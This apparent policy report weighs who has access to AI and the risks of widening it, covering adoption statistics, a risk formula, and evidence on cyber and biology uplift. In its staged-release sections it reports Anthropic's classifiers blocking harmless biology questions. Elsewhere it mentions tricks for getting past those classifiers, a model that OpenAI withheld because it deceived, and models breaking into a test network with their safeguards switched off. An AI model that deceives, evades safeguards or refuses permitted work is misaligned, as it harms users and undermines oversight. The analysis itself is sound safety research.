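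Language can matter as much as price. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models' scores on the Japanese version of a general knowledge test rose from about 50% to 80% between March 2023 and August 2024, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. On a harder test in 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. In South Korea, ChatGPT use surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Smaller languages are further behind. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

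Access to a hosted model may not last, since the developer can withdraw it and a government can order the developer to do so. A hospital that rebuilds its records system around a hosted model risks losing that access, and user statistics don't measure this risk.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes some of the widest estimates of AI use, covering 147 economies. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in a given period. The world figure reached 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The figures below separate the Global North, broadly the richer countries, from the Global South.

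| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, which is true in percentage points. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the whole period, so the ratio between them hardly changed. If that growth continued, the South would reach the North's present level in about three years. AI can change a lot in that time, so a three-year lag may still count as falling behind.

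The differences between countries are much larger. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3% and Singapore followed with 64.3%, while Thailand had 13.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0%.

Microsoft attributes the gap between North and South to electricity, internet access and digital skills. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter rates by those figures puts use among people with internet access at roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South. The calculation is crude because the numbers come from different years and age groups, but it suggests that getting people online would close a good part of the gap, though not all of it.

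Microsoft builds its estimates from anonymised data on its own users, collected from more than a billion Windows devices according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the data for people who have other devices or use AI on their phones. The estimates are therefore probably least reliable where most people go online only by phone, as in many poor countries. Coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The estimates also don't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from those who work with one all day.

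Anthropic's index has the opposite weakness, because it counts use rather than users. Anthropic (2026) divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Yet Anthropic reports that by that November India had 5.8% of all Claude use, more than any country except the United States. The score is a better guide to whether access is broad than the total, which would matter to a company looking for customers.

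Between August and November 2025, Anthropic saw no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, had risen from 45% to 48%. The change is small, and the data cover only one company's product, which appeals especially to programmers. A country where everyone uses a rival chatbot would therefore appear in these data to have poor access.

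### Where the computing power is

The countries with the most computing power are not the ones where the largest share of people use AI. The United States and China have 86% of the world's data-centre capacity between them, according to a November 2025 Microsoft report covered in ИноСМИ's *"Разрыв особенно велик": в отчете Microsoft об ИИ вскрылось неприятное* (2026). But Microsoft estimated that only 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese were using AI, well below the rates in Singapore and the Emirates. People can use a hosted model from almost anywhere with a good connection, so their country doesn't need many data centres of its own.

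A country can have many AI users but lack the means to build AI, because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. It can also lack a say in the rules for AI. In late 2023, *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, by four leaders of a United Nations advisory body on AI (Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues), argued that global governance should ensure broad access to computing power, data and talent. It also complained that most of the world, especially the Global South, had been absent from discussions about governance.

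The 86% figure is also incomplete. Not all data-centre capacity is suitable for AI, and a data centre's location doesn't determine who owns its chips or who may rent them. An American company could run a data centre in Malaysia for customers in Europe, which would raise Malaysia's share of capacity without giving Malaysian researchers any more access to computing power.

### When access doesn't bring benefit

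Anthropic found that coursework makes up a larger part of Claude use in the poorest countries than anywhere else, so it matters whether AI helps people learn. Suppose two schools give every pupil the same AI tutor. In one, a teacher builds lessons around it and checks what the pupils have understood. In the other, pupils log in on their own, and most of them either ignore the tutor or let it do their homework. Both schools have access, and the pupils who hand over their homework would even appear in usage statistics as the most active users, though they may learn less than they would have without the tutor.

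Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the user's questions, and concluded that countries with better-educated populations may be better placed to benefit from AI, whatever their rates of use. The finding is only a correlation, and well-educated users may simply ask harder questions. But if Anthropic is right, equal access would still leave part of the gap in how much countries benefit from AI.

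Experience also seems to matter. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 4 points when Anthropic compared similar tasks, models and countries. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got little from it may have left. The result also depends on Claude's own ratings of which conversations succeeded. If the learning explanation is right, access alone won't give latecomers the same benefits as early users.

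The World Bank makes a similar point about whole countries. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, it argues that poor electricity supply, data, skills, management and institutions limit what countries can do with AI. It recommends that developing economies adapt cheap, specialised "small AI" to local languages and needs instead of building frontier models.

### Does access raise welfare?

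Altman and Pachocki argue for access by comparing AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Pumps, refrigerators and electric light saved work and lengthened the day, and people later found uses that nobody had planned. OpenAI had earlier predicted that advanced AI would become a basic utility "on par with electricity, clean water, or food". The argument depends on three assumptions: that AI helps with things people care about, that people are good judges of what those things are, and that lack of access is the main obstacle.

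The last assumption is the weak one, judging by the World Bank's list of obstacles. The electricity comparison raises another difficulty. Altman and Pachocki note that the average lifespan had grown by about 23 years by the end of the century, and they credit much of the progress to health care, sanitation and living standards. Many of those benefits reached people through hospitals and waterworks rather than through electricity at home. Similarly, a clinic with a good diagnostic system might do more for its patients than a chatbot on each patient's phone.

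Seger and colleagues point out that AI can offer medical advice to people who can't afford or reach a doctor, and can help people with little education write a formal complaint. A chatbot may be the best help these people can get. The welfare argument for giving them a reliable system in their own language is strong. It is weaker for giving everyone the most powerful model, especially when a few users could do serious harm with it.

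### Does access spread power?

OpenAI's other main argument for broad access is that whoever controls a transformative technology gains power over everyone else, so the technology should be in as many hands as possible. Altman and Pachocki write that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while widely shared power makes them more resilient and free.

Widespread use of AI doesn't by itself give people control over it. The Decoder observed that when Altman contrasted a few companies controlling superintelligence with power spread among the people, he didn't offer competing providers as an alternative. He focused on equipping users with AGI, which lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. If a billion people depend on one company's model, that company still decides what the model refuses, what it costs and when it changes.

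Letting more people use AI does spread some power. A tenant who can write a good legal letter with AI is in a better position against a landlord, and a small firm that uses AI to program can compete with a larger one. But these users gain power relative to landlords and competitors, not relative to OpenAI, and the argument for broad access needs both. Altman and Pachocki also want many companies, communities and countries to "build, benefit, and hold power", which goes beyond use.

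OpenAI's answer to the problem of the central provider is to have democratic processes, not AI labs alone, determine key decisions. This is a good answer in principle. People already depend on monopolies for water and electricity, and many governments make that tolerable by controlling prices and limiting when a supplier can cut someone off. If OpenAI takes its own comparison with utilities seriously, it should expect similar rules. It wrote in 2025 that accountability to public institutions should be the priority.

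OpenAI has so far handed over little decision-making power. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offered a set of policy ideas for others to improve or choose among "through the democratic process". OpenAI received more than 400 responses and offered research grants of up to $100,000. This is consultation, and OpenAI remains free to ignore the responses. The respondents also choose themselves, so they have only a weak claim to speak for the public. The Decoder asked how democratic decisions would work while AI labs put millions into lobbying through Super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums.

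*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more demanding standard called "Democracy Levels", a set of milestones for organisations that want to make their decisions about AI more democratic. It describes two experiments in public participation, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as promising first steps. OpenAI could make its promise easier to check by naming the decisions it would hand over and the body that would make them.

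### Does gradual access help society adapt?

The third argument is for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step. Developers can't foresee everything people will do with a model, so they learn from real use and correct what goes wrong. Schools, employers and regulators also get used to each new ability before the next one arrives. Altman and Pachocki compare this with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, driving licences, traffic laws and crash tests.

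The comparison with cars also raises the main objection to iterative deployment. Many of those protections came decades after the first cars, and a great many people died in the meantime. Society could learn slowly because each crash was local and cars didn't become several times more powerful every year. Iterative deployment similarly depends on the harm at each step being small enough to recover from and the steps being far enough apart for people to respond.

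OpenAI has acknowledged that these conditions may fail. In 2025 it distinguished between AI as a "normal technology", which society can adapt to with familiar tools, and superintelligence that develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. It put the AI of that time in the first category. It doubted that typical regulation could do much about superintelligence, and expected companies to work closely with several governments on it. So the argument for gradual access is stronger for modest improvements than for the systems OpenAI most wants to build.

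To adapt to a technology, people also have to use it. OpenAI described the gap between what most people did with AI and what it could do as "immense". More than four in five working-age people did not use generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. A teacher who has only seen a free chatbot is poorly prepared for an agent that can complete a term's coursework. Such limited use weakens the claim that society has been adapting, but it is also a reason to widen access to models that developers already consider safe before they release much stronger ones.

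## When wider access makes AI more dangerous, and when it makes it safer

Wider access is easy to justify for a model that developers already consider safe. It is harder to justify for dual-use capabilities, such as finding software flaws, because they help attackers as well as defenders. Every new user brings some benefit, and some users help protect everyone else, but each also adds a tiny chance of serious misuse. The total chance is negligible with a few hundred users but may not be with hundreds of millions.

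### A simple calculation

A rough formula shows what the decision depends on. A developer should widen access when:

benefit + defensive gain > P × H × (1 − s) × (1 − c)

The left side adds the value of ordinary use to the value of the attacks that defenders prevent with the model's help. The right side is the expected harm:

- P is the chance that at least one user makes a serious attempt to cause harm. If each of N users independently has the same small chance q of trying, then P = 1 − (1 − q)^N.
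- H is the harm from a successful attempt.
- s is the share of attempts that safeguards stop.
- c is the share of attempts that attackers could have carried out anyway, with other tools.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to open a model to a million people, each of whom has a 2 in 10 million chance of attempting a serious attack. Wider access would bring $250 million in gains, and a successful attack would cost $5 billion. Safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and attackers could have managed half of them without the model. The chance that at least one person attempts an attack is about 18%, so the expected loss without safeguards is about $906 million. Safeguards cut this to $91 million, and excluding attacks that could have happened without the model halves it to $45 million. The gains are larger, so the developer should widen access.

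| | Harm (H) | Safeguards stop (s) | Possible anyway (c) | Expected harm | Widen access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $5 billion | 90% | 50% | $45 million | Yes |
| No safeguards, no other tools | $5 billion | 0% | 0% | $906 million | No |
| Catastrophic harm | $1 trillion | 90% | 50% | $9 billion | No |

In the original example, each new user adds about $50 of expected harm and an average of $250 of gain. If a successful attack cost $1 trillion, each user would add about $10,000 of expected harm. Access could still make sense for a company that maintains widely used software, but not for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

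Much of the public argument over access is about how large these quantities are. People who think attackers already have good tools put c close to 1 and see little reason for limits. People who worry about pandemics think H is so large that the other numbers hardly matter.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula treats a $1 trillion loss as 200 times worse than a $5 billion one. This is reasonable if people can rebuild, but it's a poor guide to a pandemic or to losing control of AI, because nobody can reverse the deaths and there may be no chance to correct the mistake. For harms like these, a developer might reasonably limit the probability it will accept, however large the gains.

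The benefits and harms of wider access often fall on different people. The developer and its users receive most of the ordinary benefit, while an attack carried out with the model may harm a hospital that never opened an account. A company that considers only its own revenue will tend to widen access too far unless the law makes it liable for harm to outsiders. It may also undervalue defence, since fixing a software flaw protects many people who never pay for the model.

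The hardest number to estimate is q. Nobody knows how many people in a million would attempt a disaster, and the rate probably depends on what the model can do. If q in the original example were ten times higher, the formula would give an expected harm of $216 million, still slightly less than the gain. But at that rate the developer should expect two serious attempts, and the formula includes the harm from only one. Counting both raises the expected harm to $500 million, which reverses the decision.

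Developers have better evidence about s, but it is easy to misread. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are shares of requests, not of attacks. If an attacker rephrases a request ten times, and each version has an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one will succeed about 59% of the time. But a real attack usually needs many useful answers, and monitoring may catch the attacker before the tenth try. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. The true value of s could therefore be well above or below 90%.

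### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, given what people could already do without it. The term c accounts for it in the formula. A chatbot that recites a published list of common passwords adds almost no risk, because anyone can download the list.

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. It first gave the model to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software, in a programme named Project Glasswing. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the dispute over Mythos was mainly about whether it was significantly better than existing models at finding and exploiting flaws. If older models could do largely the same, withholding Mythos protected few people and delayed its benefits.

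The size of a marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer, Reflection, compared its Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using only the model assigned to them, and did no laboratory work. The result was not statistically significant and included a large outlier. Reflection still concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was too small to establish this, especially since it was designed to compare the two models with each other, not with having no AI.

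Comparing each new model only with the last one can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each of five releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the chance by 61%. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone.

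### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Defenders have one large advantage in cybersecurity. When a company fixes a flaw in popular software, the update protects everyone who installs it from attacks that use that flaw. If wider access to AI helps defenders find flaws before attackers do, it can make everyone safer, including people who never use AI.

But after a defender finds a flaw, someone still has to write the repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that missed the update. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). This is plausible, because a hospital that lets an AI agent search its network for flaws has to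 worry about the agent crashing the network, whereas an intruder doesn't.

The balance also depends on which skills AI improves. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding flaws from developing exploits (turning known flaws into working attacks). Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit development and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

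The evidence on finding software flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

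Exploit development helps defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos raised fewer false alarms, which saves engineers a lot of checking. Epoch AI still concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

Some security professionals thought the concern was overblown. Isaac Evans, founder of the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said there was little evidence of how its abilities would carry over to real attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

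The strongest test result since then came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation, of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

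Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the result indicates what an attacker could do with stolen weights or after getting past the safeguards, not what the public version will do for an ordinary user. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. The network had no active defenders and was smaller than most corporate networks. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords. The models had no internet access. AISI considers the result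 a minimum for what they can do. That is reasonable for their skill at attacking, but the test can't show whether they would evade an alert security team.

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top tier. A model that can break into every simulated network of one kind may still fail against many real targets.

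The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers exploited known weaknesses, using software built for testing defences together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. They did not need a model like Mythos, so tighter limits on the best hosted models would probably not have stopped many of them.

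### Does AI help novices with laboratory biology?

If AI does help attackers in biology, wider access brings much less defensive benefit to offset the harm. Defenders have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and a million more chatbot users would speed up little of that work. Altman has called for countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Lehane has backed a California bill that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, a barrier that doesn't depend on any AI developer's safeguards.

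The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology found no significant effect on its main measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no help with the tasks. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the models' capabilities rather than the effect of their safeguards.

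Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and an analysis combining all the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with wide uncertainty. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

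A reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND makes these results less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so inexperience with laboratory work was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which may not lead to better laboratory work, but the trial's result could already be out of date.

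AI seems to help novices much more with biology on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The other laboratory trials are too small to be conclusive. Two of them, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), had eight and ten participants.

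Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI's help to experts matters more and will come sooner. People with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better, so a model that is useless to a beginner might still save them months. But there are far fewer such people, and many of them can already do much of the work without AI. A trial with trained participants would be more informative about the worst cases, but harder to design and run safely.

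GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials every six months if possible, and notes that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects. It advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This is sensible because a trial takes months, and a developer that waits for a clear positive result may have released the model before getting one.

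### When the most optimistic developer decides

The formula assumes that a single developer makes the decision. But several developers may have similar models, and access becomes wide as soon as one of them releases its own. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own estimate of whether the step is good. The step happens if even one of them thinks it is good, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and that actor is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

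Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance of a harmful release is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 88% with twenty, even though no individual developer is more reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that actors in this position become less willing to act alone and give more weight to one another's judgement.

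Developers make some of the same errors because they run similar tests and read the same research. Each additional developer therefore adds less to the risk that someone releases a dangerous model, but similar commercial pressures could make all of them too optimistic at once. Giving every developer a veto over releases would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one would keep useful models from everybody. The case for caution is strongest when a developer can't undo a release, as with published weights.

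In spring 2026, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which some people considered equally good at hacking. No cyber catastrophe followed. Perhaps OpenAI judged the risk correctly, but GPT-5.5 was also weaker than the version of Mythos that Anthropic had given to its partners. Epoch AI put it only two to three months ahead of the trend. One good outcome is also weak evidence about a small risk, because a release with a 5% chance of disaster would usually end well.

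### Giving defenders a head start

Giving defenders a dangerous capability before everyone else can reduce the conflict. According to Lehane, Greg Brockman calls the time for this the "defenders window". In the formula, a head start keeps N small at first and lowers H before N grows. In the invented example of a $1 trillion attack, giving access to 1,000 users instead of a million reduces the expected harm from about $9 billion to $10 million, even if those 1,000 are no more trustworthy than anyone else.

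For this to work, defenders have to repair flaws faster than attackers get comparable tools, and the repairs have to reach the machines that need them. The evidence on the first condition is encouraging. By early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the repairs and how much came from extra money and attention, but the repairs protect people in either case.

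The second part has gone worse. Attackers have been exploiting old weaknesses, and a head start for software companies does little for a clinic that hasn't installed last year's updates. The NCSC expects many more incidents because organisations have tolerated such weaknesses for too long. Small organisations could gain a lot from an AI system that checked their networks for a few hundred dollars, but they are the least likely to be selected as defenders. Giving only big software companies a head start therefore misses much of the possible defensive gain.

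The head start also ends once open models catch up, so its usefulness depends largely on how long that takes. Developers could make better use of the time by giving early access to organisations that install software fixes as well as those that write them. A head start helps much less in biology, because even a year may be too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. The time would be better used to improve DNA screening and protections that work against many diseases.

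### Solving alignment before sharing superintelligence

Altman proposed a different order for superintelligence in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that "we do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally", and that it is then "critically important to widely distribute access to superintelligence". The technical issues include alignment, which means making an AI system reliably behave as people intend.

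Developers have good reason to fix a model's faults before widening access to it, because every copy shares them. If a million people use a model with a hidden tendency to deceive them, a single trigger could make many copies misbehave at once. A risk estimate that assumes users act independently would miss this danger. Checking users' identities and motives would not prevent it either, because it comes from the model itself.

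Alignment doesn't prevent misuse, however. A model that does what its user wants is also a better tool for a malicious user, unless it refuses harmful requests. Altman's word "societally" can be read to cover misuse, but that reading makes his condition much harder to meet, because a developer would have to solve alignment, build strong safeguards and wait for society to strengthen its defences.

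It is also unclear when alignment would count as solved. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its deception, then launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In practice, OpenAI treats alignment as a standard for each model to meet. This is more realistic than waiting for a permanent solution, but it doesn't clearly show when wide access to a far stronger model would be safe. Altman expects AI-driven change to happen "bit by bit" and to feel manageable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi replied that the present calm may simply be "how exponentials work", since the world will only look strange once someone has built superintelligence. If thezvi is right, having released weaker models without incident is poor evidence that it is time to share a much more powerful one.

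If solving alignment takes years, a few companies could control superintelligence throughout that time and use it internally to extend their lead. Altman says he wants to avoid such a concentration of control. Restricting its use for safety would be easier to defend if outside assessors could examine the system, elected governments had a say in how the companies used it, and the public received some of the benefits before getting access.

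## Staged release and access for vetted users

A developer can restrict a dangerous model without withholding it from everyone. Staged release opens the model to larger groups over time, while vetted access limits the strongest capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while monitoring for misuse.

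In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane named the general idea "structured access" and proposed that developers let people use a model without handing over the software, as with hosted access. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release, set out the options as a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let more outsiders study a system and find its faults, but give the developer less control over its use.

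Solaiman's gradient puts each system at one level. In 2026 companies began to offer the same model at several levels at once, depending on the user. Anthropic's Mythos is the clearest example.

### How Anthropic released Mythos

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model.

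On 2 June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools, so the enlarged programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

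A week later, Anthropic released one model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. Anthropic designed them to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Mythos 5 came without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, to look for attacks spread across many requests.

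A US export order took both models offline for almost three weeks in June, but the same design still applies to version 5.2, released on 9 November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Mythos 5.2 is also cheaper, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Within six months, Anthropic had replaced its list of about 50 chosen organisations with an application scheme. Security teams and biomedical researchers now apply through two verification programmes, and in October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of the cybersecurity programme.

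### The cost of blocking harmless requests

At launch, Fable's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrongful block. It is also an average over all users, so a biologist could trigger the classifiers every day even though someone writing marketing copy might never do so.

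Biologists were affected most, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Silicon Canals reported that in tests by The Verge and Business Insider, even "What are mitochondria" went to a weaker model. A global health researcher reported that sessions containing only the word "Hello" had triggered the classifier. In August a new version reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Students and doctors gained most from the change, because Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional drug development.

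Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and many tricks for getting past the classifiers only unlock requests within it. A new classifier that Anthropic trained in June to stop one such trick blocked it more than 99% of the time but also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging.

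Because serious misuse is rare, most of the people a broad filter stops will be innocent. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch every one of these but intervene in 5% of all sessions. In a million sessions, they would intervene 50,000 times, stopping 100 malicious users and affecting 49,900 sessions from people who meant no harm. This may still be justified if one of the 100 could have caused a disaster, especially since most of the innocent users still get an answer from a slightly weaker model, but it isn't justified for preventing minor crimes.

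Anthropic's count of false positives leaves out many of these people, because it includes only requests that the classifiers are not meant to block. Anthropic puts penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a network with its owner's permission, in a category that Fable is meant to block, along with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic therefore does not count a blocked request from a tester with a signed contract as a false positive, even though the tester has lost as much as someone blocked by mistake.

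The classifiers also affect work that has nothing to do with security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks with no cyber content. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a gap of 0.7 points on a related test of scientific research. The tests differ, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the safeguards have become more precise. Anthropic did report fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, which is some evidence of progress.

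Outsiders can measure false positives by sending a model harmless exam questions and counting refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this, but warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Any single result may therefore soon be out of date. Anthropic could help by regularly publishing false-positive rates for each field, counting the legitimate professional work that it blocks by design.

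### From application to removal

Vetted access is meant for people whose work the public safeguards block. Suppose a small firm that tests other companies' networks applies under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The firm first proves its identity with its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. The firm then describes its security work and how it will use Claude.

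The firm also chooses one of three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
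| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A testing firm needs the middle tier, which requires evidence. One recognised credential in the firm's own name is enough, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. Without one, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, publish information about its services, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. While Anthropic reviews the application, the firm can use the lowest tier if it qualifies.

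Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, and only as far as the tier allows. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden to everyone. An approved firm needs a second approval to work for clients, who may receive finished results but can't use the model themselves. Anthropic normally keeps the firm's data to look for misuse, and has people review what its automated systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. A firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days with better evidence, and Anthropic also decides the new application.

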